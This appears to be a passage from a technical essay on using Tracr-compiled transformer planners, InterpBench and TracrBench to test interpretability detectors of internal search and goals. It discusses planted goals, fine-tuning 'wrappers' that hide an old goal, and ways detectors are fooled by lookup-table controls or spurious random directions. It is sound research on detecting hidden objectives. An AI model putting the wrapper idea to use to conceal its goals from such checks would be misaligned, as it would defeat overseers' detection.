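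Compressing design A could cause a worse problem. When the goal is cell 3, plans ending at −3 and −1 both score 0. If space is short, *W* could give those two cells the same direction, much as it discarded the unneeded tokens in `frac_prevs`. The planner would still find every route to cell 3, but after a swap to goal −1, it would also score plans ending at −3 as 1. From cell 0 it would output LLL instead of the correct plan, LLR. Training *W* with several scoring tables in turn would make it more likely to keep all the end cells distinct.

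The ranking step is also fragile, because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100. To count the plans that beat a given plan, the network gives those plans and the beginning-of-sequence token equal attention. If interference raised the token's score from 1 to 1.05, the token would get about 150 times as much attention as any of the better plans. The count would then be near 0, and the network would rank a losing plan first.

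### Training a new network to match the program

Compression keeps the compiled components, including those that do nothing. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trained new networks from random weights, using the compiled ones as templates. Tracr programs provided the templates for 85 of the 86 networks in the collection, and the other network identifies which person in a sentence receives something.

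The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so there are spare heads that the program does not need. Gupta and colleagues match every compiled head or MLP with one in the same layer of the new network. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Choose a component of the program. In both networks, run the base input but replace that component's output with its output on the source input. Adjust the new network so that its answer matches the compiled network's.
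3. Choose a component of the new network that has no counterpart in the program and replace its output in the same way. Adjust the network so that it still gives the correct answer for the base input.
4. Run the base input without any replacement and train the network to answer correctly.

An earlier method left out step 3, so spare components could perform part of the computation. A planner's matched components might all behave as intended in step 2 while a spare head also affected the choice of plan.

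Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until steps 2 and 3 gave the required output on all validation data. In 11 of these networks, replacing any component of the intended circuit changed the output every time. Replacing a spare component never changed more than 9% of outputs. Replacing a component's output with its average separated intended from spare components about as clearly.

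Other tests were less reassuring. Setting a single spare component to zero changed up to 100% of outputs in the network that compares opening and closing parentheses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though zeroing is known to be an unreliable test. A likely cause is that step 3 requires only that a spare component's effect not vary, so the component may still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

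Replacing all the spare components with their averages simultaneously left accuracy between 63% and 100% on classification tasks. On `frac_prevs`, accuracy fell to 0% because an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the true value. Accuracy was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that tolerance is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1.

### What the training guarantees for a planner

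The training controls which heads and MLPs affect the output, but not how they encode their variables. The later benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* takes its component labels from the original RASP programs, so the labels are only as reliable as the match between network and program. Sun and Toneva, who used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce their 600 variants, warn that a network may align with a proposed algorithm without implementing it.

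Design A shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the goal is cell 3, the base input starts at cell 0 and the source input starts at cell 2. The correct answers are RRR and LRR, respectively. Replacing any component's output makes everything after it follow the source, so the required answer is always LRR. A new network could meet this requirement by looking up the answer in its first MLP and passing it from component to component. It would meet every requirement on the planner's three proper inputs without comparing plans.

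Replacing the score at only one position would close this loophole. If the training code copies only the score of RLR from the source, two plans, RLR and RRR, have a score of 1, and the tie-break selects RLR. RLR is not the answer for either input, so a network that passes along a stored answer would get it wrong.

Even then, the network would not have to compute where plans end, because its first MLP could write the scores for goal 3 directly. It would then have no endpoints to compare with a new goal. The training would therefore have to include several goals. For example, the programmer could store the goal as a fixed vector, overwrite it with other goals during training, and take the correct answers from planners compiled with those goals.

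*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that a perfect score for this kind of agreement should cover all possible interventions, but researchers usually estimate it from random samples. Design A is small enough to test exhaustively. It accepts 6,561 inputs if the positions may hold different start cells, which makes about 43 million base-source pairs for each component.

### Later changes and difficulties

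Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the networks then public and concluded that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorization. They also suspected that if training replaces only one spare head at a time, two spare heads might both carry the answer, so that one is always intact. Their version of the training replaces each spare component with a probability of 50%, which sometimes replaces all of them at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 networks they added later.

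Anders and Garriga-Alonso also trained networks in which several circuits share an MLP, with an extra token that selects the task. They hoped that individual neurons would come to serve several purposes, as neurons in trained networks often do, but did not get to test this. A planner could share its layers with a parentheses checker in the same way.

The training does not always work. Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, which left 8. Training can also be slow. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours per network, but a similar network for the sentence task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, took 70 hours on an H100 chip. A planner might be especially hard to train this way, because design A has at least six components, while the 84 circuits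 in the explanation benchmark average 1.94.

### Training further from compiled weights

A programmer can also start from the compiled weights and train the network as usual. If the planner already gives the right answers, training has little error to correct, so the weights may hardly change. Training on a new task changes the weights more, but perhaps not in the way the programmer intended.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled a network that counts the letter *a*, then trained it to count *b*. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding a constant. With a small learning rate, the network continued to attend to *a*. With a larger rate, its attention changed only when the data lacked this shortcut.

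Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. In similar experiments on networks trained to count, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old behaviour.

Design A could acquire a wrapper too. To answer correctly for goal −1 instead of goal 3, it has to output LLR in place of RRR and LLL in place of LRR. Further training could achieve this by changing only the table that turns the winning plan's number into letters, so that plan 7 becomes LLR and plan 3 becomes LLL. The planner would then answer correctly for goal −1 from every start cell while still scoring plans by whether they reach cell 3.

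A detector that read the scores would report the old goal, which is correct for the search but not for where the agent goes. Overwriting scores would expose the wrapper. For example, if a real planner for goal −1 starts from cell 0, setting the score of LLR to 0 should change its answer. Here the same edit would have no effect, because that score is already 0.

### Which tests to repeat

The compiled planner's acceptance tests apply only to the exact network that passed them. After each kind of change, the programmer has to repeat at least the following:

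| Change | Tests to repeat | Likely cause of a failed goal swap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reordering or rescaling | Agreement with the reference planner and one goal swap | The two networks have different rotations or orders of units |
| Compression | All, plus a check of every stored variable | *W* has merged outcomes that the old goal scored equally |
| Interchange training | All except the weight comparison, with scores replaced one position at a time | The network computes scores without representing where plans end |
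| Further training | All, plus a comparison with the original weights | A wrapper hides the old goal, or the search has changed |

Two networks from separate interchange training runs have different weights throughout, so comparing their weights is useless, and copying a scoring block from one to the other would probably fail. The programmer could instead freeze all of a trained planner except its scoring MLP and train that MLP on the new goal. If this fails, the rest of the planner probably cannot serve the new goal. If it succeeds, the MLP may have learned by itself to predict where plans end, since it still receives the start cell and the plan's number.

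The network may still be searching even if the swap fails. If overwriting a plan's score still changes the choice in the expected way, the network can compare options, but only for one goal. If overwriting scores also has no effect, the programmer has lost the main evidence that the network searches.

Finding the goal with a probe is not enough to pass. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks in which one internal bit correctly gave the size of 99.0% of mismatched digits, but the output never used that bit. A planner could similarly keep a readable copy of its goal that has no effect on its choice. The paper's method chooses the intervention that takes the least effort among those on which the remaining explanations disagree. In one setting, it needed at most six interventions to choose among 64 candidates. For a planner,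 replacing only RLR's score is a good intervention because a search and a stored answer lead to different results.

### Why realism costs certainty

Trained networks are hard to read partly because training is free to choose its own codes and to spread work over any components that help. A method that allows the same freedom also allows the network to depart from its program. Gupta and colleagues compared several kinds of network with ones trained in the ordinary way. They measured how much the distribution of weights differed on one task, and how closely accuracy matched on five tasks after an automatic method had removed components it judged irrelevant:

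| Network | Difference in weights (0 = identical) | Correlation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange training with step 3 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Interchange training without step 3 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The networks trained without step 3 were slightly more realistic by both measures, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support firm conclusions. Without step 3, however, the spare components affected the output. The networks trained with step 3 had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until every check was perfect, and the small gradients may have made detectors that rely on them less effective.

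Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that when a method fails to find a benchmark's labelled features, either the method is bad or the training has not produced the intended circuit. Building several versions of the same planner would help show which. A detector that finds the goal in the plain network but misses it after a rotation has failed, because the rotation leaves the mechanism unchanged. If it first fails on the compressed or retrained version, researchers have to check that the network still implements the intended circuit before they can blame the detector.

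## Testing detectors of internal search on compiled planners

A detector might report three things about a network: whether it searches, which components predict outcomes, score them and choose among them, and what goal the search has. With a compiled planner, researchers can check all three against the program. They should grade each one separately, because a detector could find the scores in design A, the planner that lists all eight three-move plans, and still report the wrong goal.

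### A test set with known answers

Researchers could build most of the test set from design A by changing one thing at a time:

| Network | Does it search? | Which parts do what? | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, goal 3 | Yes | Layer 1 predicts, layer 2 scores, layers 3–5 choose | Cell 3 |
| Design A, goal −1 | Yes | The same | Cell −1 |
| Three-layer design A | Yes | Layer 1 predicts and scores in one table, layers 2–3 choose | Cell 3, not stored separately |
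| Lookup table | No | No part predicts, scores or compares | None |
| Ignored scores | No | Layer 1 predicts and layer 2 scores, but a table supplies the answer | None that affects the answer |
| Design A, rotated | Yes | The same layers as design A, in new directions | Cell 3 |
| Design A, compressed | Yes, if it still passes the planner's own tests | The same layers, with codes that researchers have to measure | Cell 3, on the same condition |

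The control is a lookup table that stores one plan for each start cell. Tracr needs only one MLP to implement it, so a detector could recognize the control by its size. The programmer should therefore make it as deep as the planner and have an attention head copy the answer to every position. The two networks then give the same outputs on the three proper inputs, in which every position holds the same start cell, but their outputs can still differ on the other 6,558. Researchers should either run detectors on proper inputs only or compile a table with a row for each of the 6,561 possible inputs.

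In the network with ignored scores, the first two layers compute end cells and scores as in design A, but the answer comes from a lookup table. Tracr traces a program back from its output, so it would probably leave out scores that the output never used. The programmer can keep them by ending the program with a function that takes the table's answer and the score but returns only the answer.

Detectors that test a component by setting its output to zero give the wrong result on this network. The final lookup writes nothing when a score is empty, so the scores seem to matter even though the network ignores their values. Copying in valid scores from another run is a better test. If the agent starts at cell 0, scores copied from a run that starts at cell 2 change the real planner's answer from RRR to LRR, but the answer stays RRR in the network that ignores them.

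For the question about components, researchers should count false alarms as well as hits. Seven of design A's ten attention and MLP blocks contribute to its computation, so a detector that flagged every block would find all seven with only three false alarms.

Researchers should rotate and compress the controls too, or a detector could pass by labeling every rotated network a planner. They should also hold out a different kind of planner until the detector is finished. Copies of design A with different goals differ in only a few numbers, so success on all of them is little more evidence than success on one. Design B, which spreads distances from the goal, would be a harder test.

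### A detector that passes for the wrong reason

Suppose a detector reports search whenever most of a network's weights are zero and some of the others are very large. Researchers try it on nine versions of design A, one for each cell where a plan can end, and on nine ordinary trained networks that do not plan. It gets all 18 right. They then add the controls:

| Networks | Number | Detector's report | Correct |
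|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 9 | Search | 9 |
| Trained networks that do not plan | 9 | No search | 9 |
| Lookup tables | 9 | Search | 0 |
| Networks with ignored scores | 9 | Search | 0 |
| Rotated planners | 9 | No search | 0 |

The detector now scores 18 out of 45, or 40%. It recognizes networks that came from Tracr, whether or not they search. Lookup tables come from the same compiler and have the same kind of weights, so the detector raises a false alarm for every one. Rotation fills in most of the zeros in the weights, so the detector misses rotated planners even though they still do exactly the same computation.

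### When several goals fit the same choices

The planners that reward cell −3 and cell −2 both answer LLL from every start cell, and so does a planner that rewards no cell, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which goal, if any, each one has.

Such ties are common even in a planner this small. Design A's scoring table gives each of nine end cells a score of 0 or 1, so 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 tables are possible. The planner for cell 3 outputs RRR from cell 0, LLL from cell 1 and LRR from cell 2. To produce these outputs, a table must give cell 3 a score of 1 and cells −3, −1 and 1 a score of 0, because otherwise an earlier plan in the list would win. Cell 5 can have either score, since the plan that reaches it from cell 2 comes last.

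The remaining cells, −2, 0, 2 and 4, matter only when the agent starts at cell 1. The answer there is LLL if the table rewards none of them (1 possibility), or if it rewards −2, whether or not it rewards the other three (8 possibilities). That makes 9 × 2 = 18 tables in all, so a single lookup table is the control for 18 different planners.

A detector that reads the scores can do better, because some plan ends at each of the nine cells. But suppose it can only run the network from cells 1 and 2, as in the earlier example of a planted goal, where the planner rewards red cells at 3 and −3 instead of the door at 3. No plan from those start cells ends at −3. The number of scoring tables that fit then depends on the evidence:

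| Evidence | All three start cells | Only cells 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answers | 18 | 36 |
| Scores inside the network | 1 | 2 |
| Weights of the scoring table | 1 | 1 |

Scores from cells 1 and 2 alone are consistent with the network rewarding either cell 3 alone or both 3 and −3, so a detector given only those scores should report both possibilities. A detector that reports just one should lose marks even if it is correct. A detector that reports scores of 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0 should get full marks, because the planner only uses the scores to compare plans.

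### Circuit discovery

Researchers have used compiled networks to test methods that look for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from a network's output, replacing each connection's value and discarding the connection if this makes little difference. ACDC recovered the complete circuits of the compiled toy models when it used zeros as the replacement values. Lindner and colleagues cite this work as a successful use of Tracr.

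On the network with ignored scores, replacement values of zero would probably make ACDC keep the scoring block, while values from other inputs should let ACDC discard it. Even a perfect circuit would not show whether a network searches. ACDC could correctly identify the working parts of both design A and the lookup table, but a researcher would still have to work out what those parts do.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks, which they had trained to follow compiled programs. ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. A randomly chosen result from ACDC would beat one from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. Earlier tests on a few tasks had found no significant difference between the two.

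Those earlier tests relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which can be incomplete. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, for deciding which person in a sentence receives something, leaves out the first layer's MLP because the original researchers did not study it. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing that MLP's output changed the answer in 99.9% of cases. A method that correctly included the MLP would score lower because its result would not match the published circuit.

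### Collections of compiled programs

To test a detector properly, researchers need many compiled networks, but RASP programs are slow to write by hand. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) used language models to write them, producing a collection of 121 programs with their compiled networks. Each program had to compile, pass Tracr's validator and give the right answers on 1,000 test inputs, both as RASP code and as a transformer.

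GPT-4-turbo did best, writing 57 of the 101 test programs correctly with up to five attempts at each. Most of the 57 were easy, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs themselves. When the model could use ordinary Python for the same tasks, it got 96% right. These results are from 2024, and language models can now write the weights of whole game-playing networks, so they could probably write planners and matching controls too.

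The programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer list for TracrBench perform tasks such as sorting, counting, finding the median, and swapping the largest and smallest numbers. None of them plans or has a planted goal. The same is true of the tasks that Gupta and colleagues list for InterpBench, which bases 59 of its 86 networks on TracrBench programs. This check covered only these two main collections, so a published benchmark with a compiled planner and a planted goal may exist elsewhere.

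One TracrBench program shows why researchers should not take the labels for a search test directly from source code. The program checks whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors in a loop, but the loop is ordinary Python inside an elementwise operation, so it runs only while Tracr is compiling. The compiled network contains a table of the results and tries no divisors. The version printed in the paper also counts 4 as prime because its loop stops before trying 2, and the compiled table would contain the same mistake.

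### Decompilers

A decompiler turns weights back into a program. If it worked reliably, a researcher could read the program to see whether it searches and what it searches for.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from their compiled weights, using about 533,000 random programs. When tested on 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly. Including these exact matches, 73% of the programs it produced gave the same outputs as the originals on the test inputs.

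The 73% counts every decompiled program with the right outputs, even if its mechanism is wrong. A lookup table that gave the same answers as a planner would count as a success. However, many of the programs that matched only in their outputs may still have had the right mechanism. In one example, the decompiler confused two functions that differ only for negative numbers, in a place where negative numbers never occur. The share of programs with the right mechanism therefore lies between 26% and 73%.

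The training programs were also unlike planners. Thurnherr and Riesen left out programs with more than two two-input elementwise operations because these could take minutes to compile. Design A has two such operations, which is within this limit, but design B has seven. The decompiler also chooses functions from a fixed list, so it could describe design A's formula for the end cell only if that formula were on the list.

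*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) also reports 73%, but this figure is the highest share of individual program tokens that a decompiler got right on plain Tracr networks. Baker points out that someone could write an exact procedure for reversing Tracr, but that it would be of little use on trained networks. A learned decompiler might adapt better, so Baker also trained decompilers on compressed networks and on networks trained from scratch to reproduce the output of each compiled block.

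Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles, so the approach would be impractical for large language models. They suggest the smaller task of detecting particular features, such as backdoors, without recovering the whole program. Search could be one of those features. The training data would then need to include both planners and lookup tables with the same behaviour. Otherwise, the detector could learn to recognize something other than search that the planners have in common.

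### Telling apart algorithms with the same behaviour

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a test for search, because they compare networks that give the same answers in different ways.

Sun and Toneva tested their method on compiled sorting and counting algorithms for the same task. In each round, the method takes one variant of each of the two networks, made so that it keeps the original's algorithm. It then checks whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the algorithms are the same, the variant should be closer only about half the time. For *n* rounds, which make 2*n* comparisons, the score is

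$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|,$$

where *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer. With 100 rounds, *s* = 100 gives a score of 1, and *s* = 200 gives 0. The average of 0.43 between sorting algorithms corresponds to the variant being closer in about 157 of 200 comparisons.

A researcher could use this method to compare an unknown network with both a compiled planner and a lookup table, without first locating any scores. But an intermediate result like 0.43 would be hard to interpret. The researcher would also learn little about the network's goal, because two copies of design A with different goals run almost the same algorithm.

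Sun and Toneva also applied their method to trained language models. On the task of deciding who receives something, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average, pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92 on average, and pairs from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could explain some of the gap.

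At several intermediate steps of the two compiled programs that agree at all 98 scored positions, Lžičař removed a pair of variables that the compiler had named. This changed 17 of the 98 outputs. The test was whether small changes along a candidate pair of directions could predict this effect on new inputs. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting no effect:

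| Candidate pair | Error |
|---|---|
| The compiler's own variables | Almost exactly 0 |
| Best of the wrongly chosen named variables | 0.67–0.69 |
| Typical random pair | 0.59–0.67 |
| Best of 500 random pairs | 0.009–0.058 |

Among 500 random pairs, at least one always came close to the right answer. The test would have looked very reliable if the wrongly chosen variables had been the only comparison. A search detector that tries hundreds of directions and reports the best one could also find convincing "scores" by chance, so researchers should compare its result with the best of an equal number of random directions.

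Lžičař's result also depended on letting candidates fit the effect only by scaling each of their two directions separately. When candidates could mix the two directions freely, at least 99.8% of random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair in three of the four intermediate tests.

### Is passing only a minimum bar?

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success as only a minimum bar, for the further reason that compiled models are more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas. Their advice seems right. The detector of large, sparse weights passes a test without controls, and an exact decompiler for Tracr would pass even a good test, but neither would be useful on trained networks. Compiled networks are also easier for real methods to analyze. In almost every case, ACDC located the right components in plain Tracr networks at least as well as in InterpBench's more realistic versions.

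Passing the test means even less if developers tuned the detector on the test networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend using TracrBench to test methods but not to develop them.

The other half of the argument is that a detector that fails on compiled networks will also fail on trained ones. Thurnherr and Scheurer reason that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on the simpler ones that Tracr compiles. Gupta and colleagues similarly claim that if a method cannot find the right circuits in InterpBench, its results on the most advanced language models will not be reliable.

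This is less convincing because simpler networks are not easier for every method. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may depend on properties that only real models have. Gupta and colleagues, for example, did not test sparse autoencoders because their networks contain too few features for the results to be informative.

In their own results, edge attribution patching may be an exception. This method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did worst of the five. A version that averages gradients over a range of values was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The poor result may therefore reflect these networks' unusually small gradients more than how the method would perform on other networks.

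A gradient-based detector could have a similar problem with design A. Gradients measure the response to an extremely small change, but the planner's ranking step writes the same rank until its input crosses a threshold. The gradient can therefore be close to zero even for a score that decides the answer, and the detector would mark that score as unimportant. Trained networks usually respond more smoothly, so this failure would be weak evidence against using the detector on them.

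### When a failure counts

The most useful check is whether the detector can tell a planner from a lookup table when both have the kind of weights it was built for. A detector designed for trained networks might report search in every plain Tracr network, including the lookup tables, only because the weights are unfamiliar. To test this, researchers can train one new network to imitate the planner and another to imitate the lookup table, then confirm that each still uses the intended mechanism. If the detector can tell these two apart, its failure on the plain networks matters little. If it still reports search in both, unfamiliar weights no longer explain the failure, and it counts against the detector.

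Some failures count against a detector even without this extra step. A detector meant to work on any transformer should work on a compiled one. So should a detector that looks for goals by replacing internal values with valid ones from other runs, because this method does not need small gradients, dense weights or layer normalization, and replacing the right scores changes design A's answer. If the detector still misses those scores, it probably looked in the wrong place or replaced too many values at once.

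A detector that works by asking a model questions in English cannot run on design A, because the planner's only inputs are start cells. Researchers should leave such a detector out of the results rather than record a miss.
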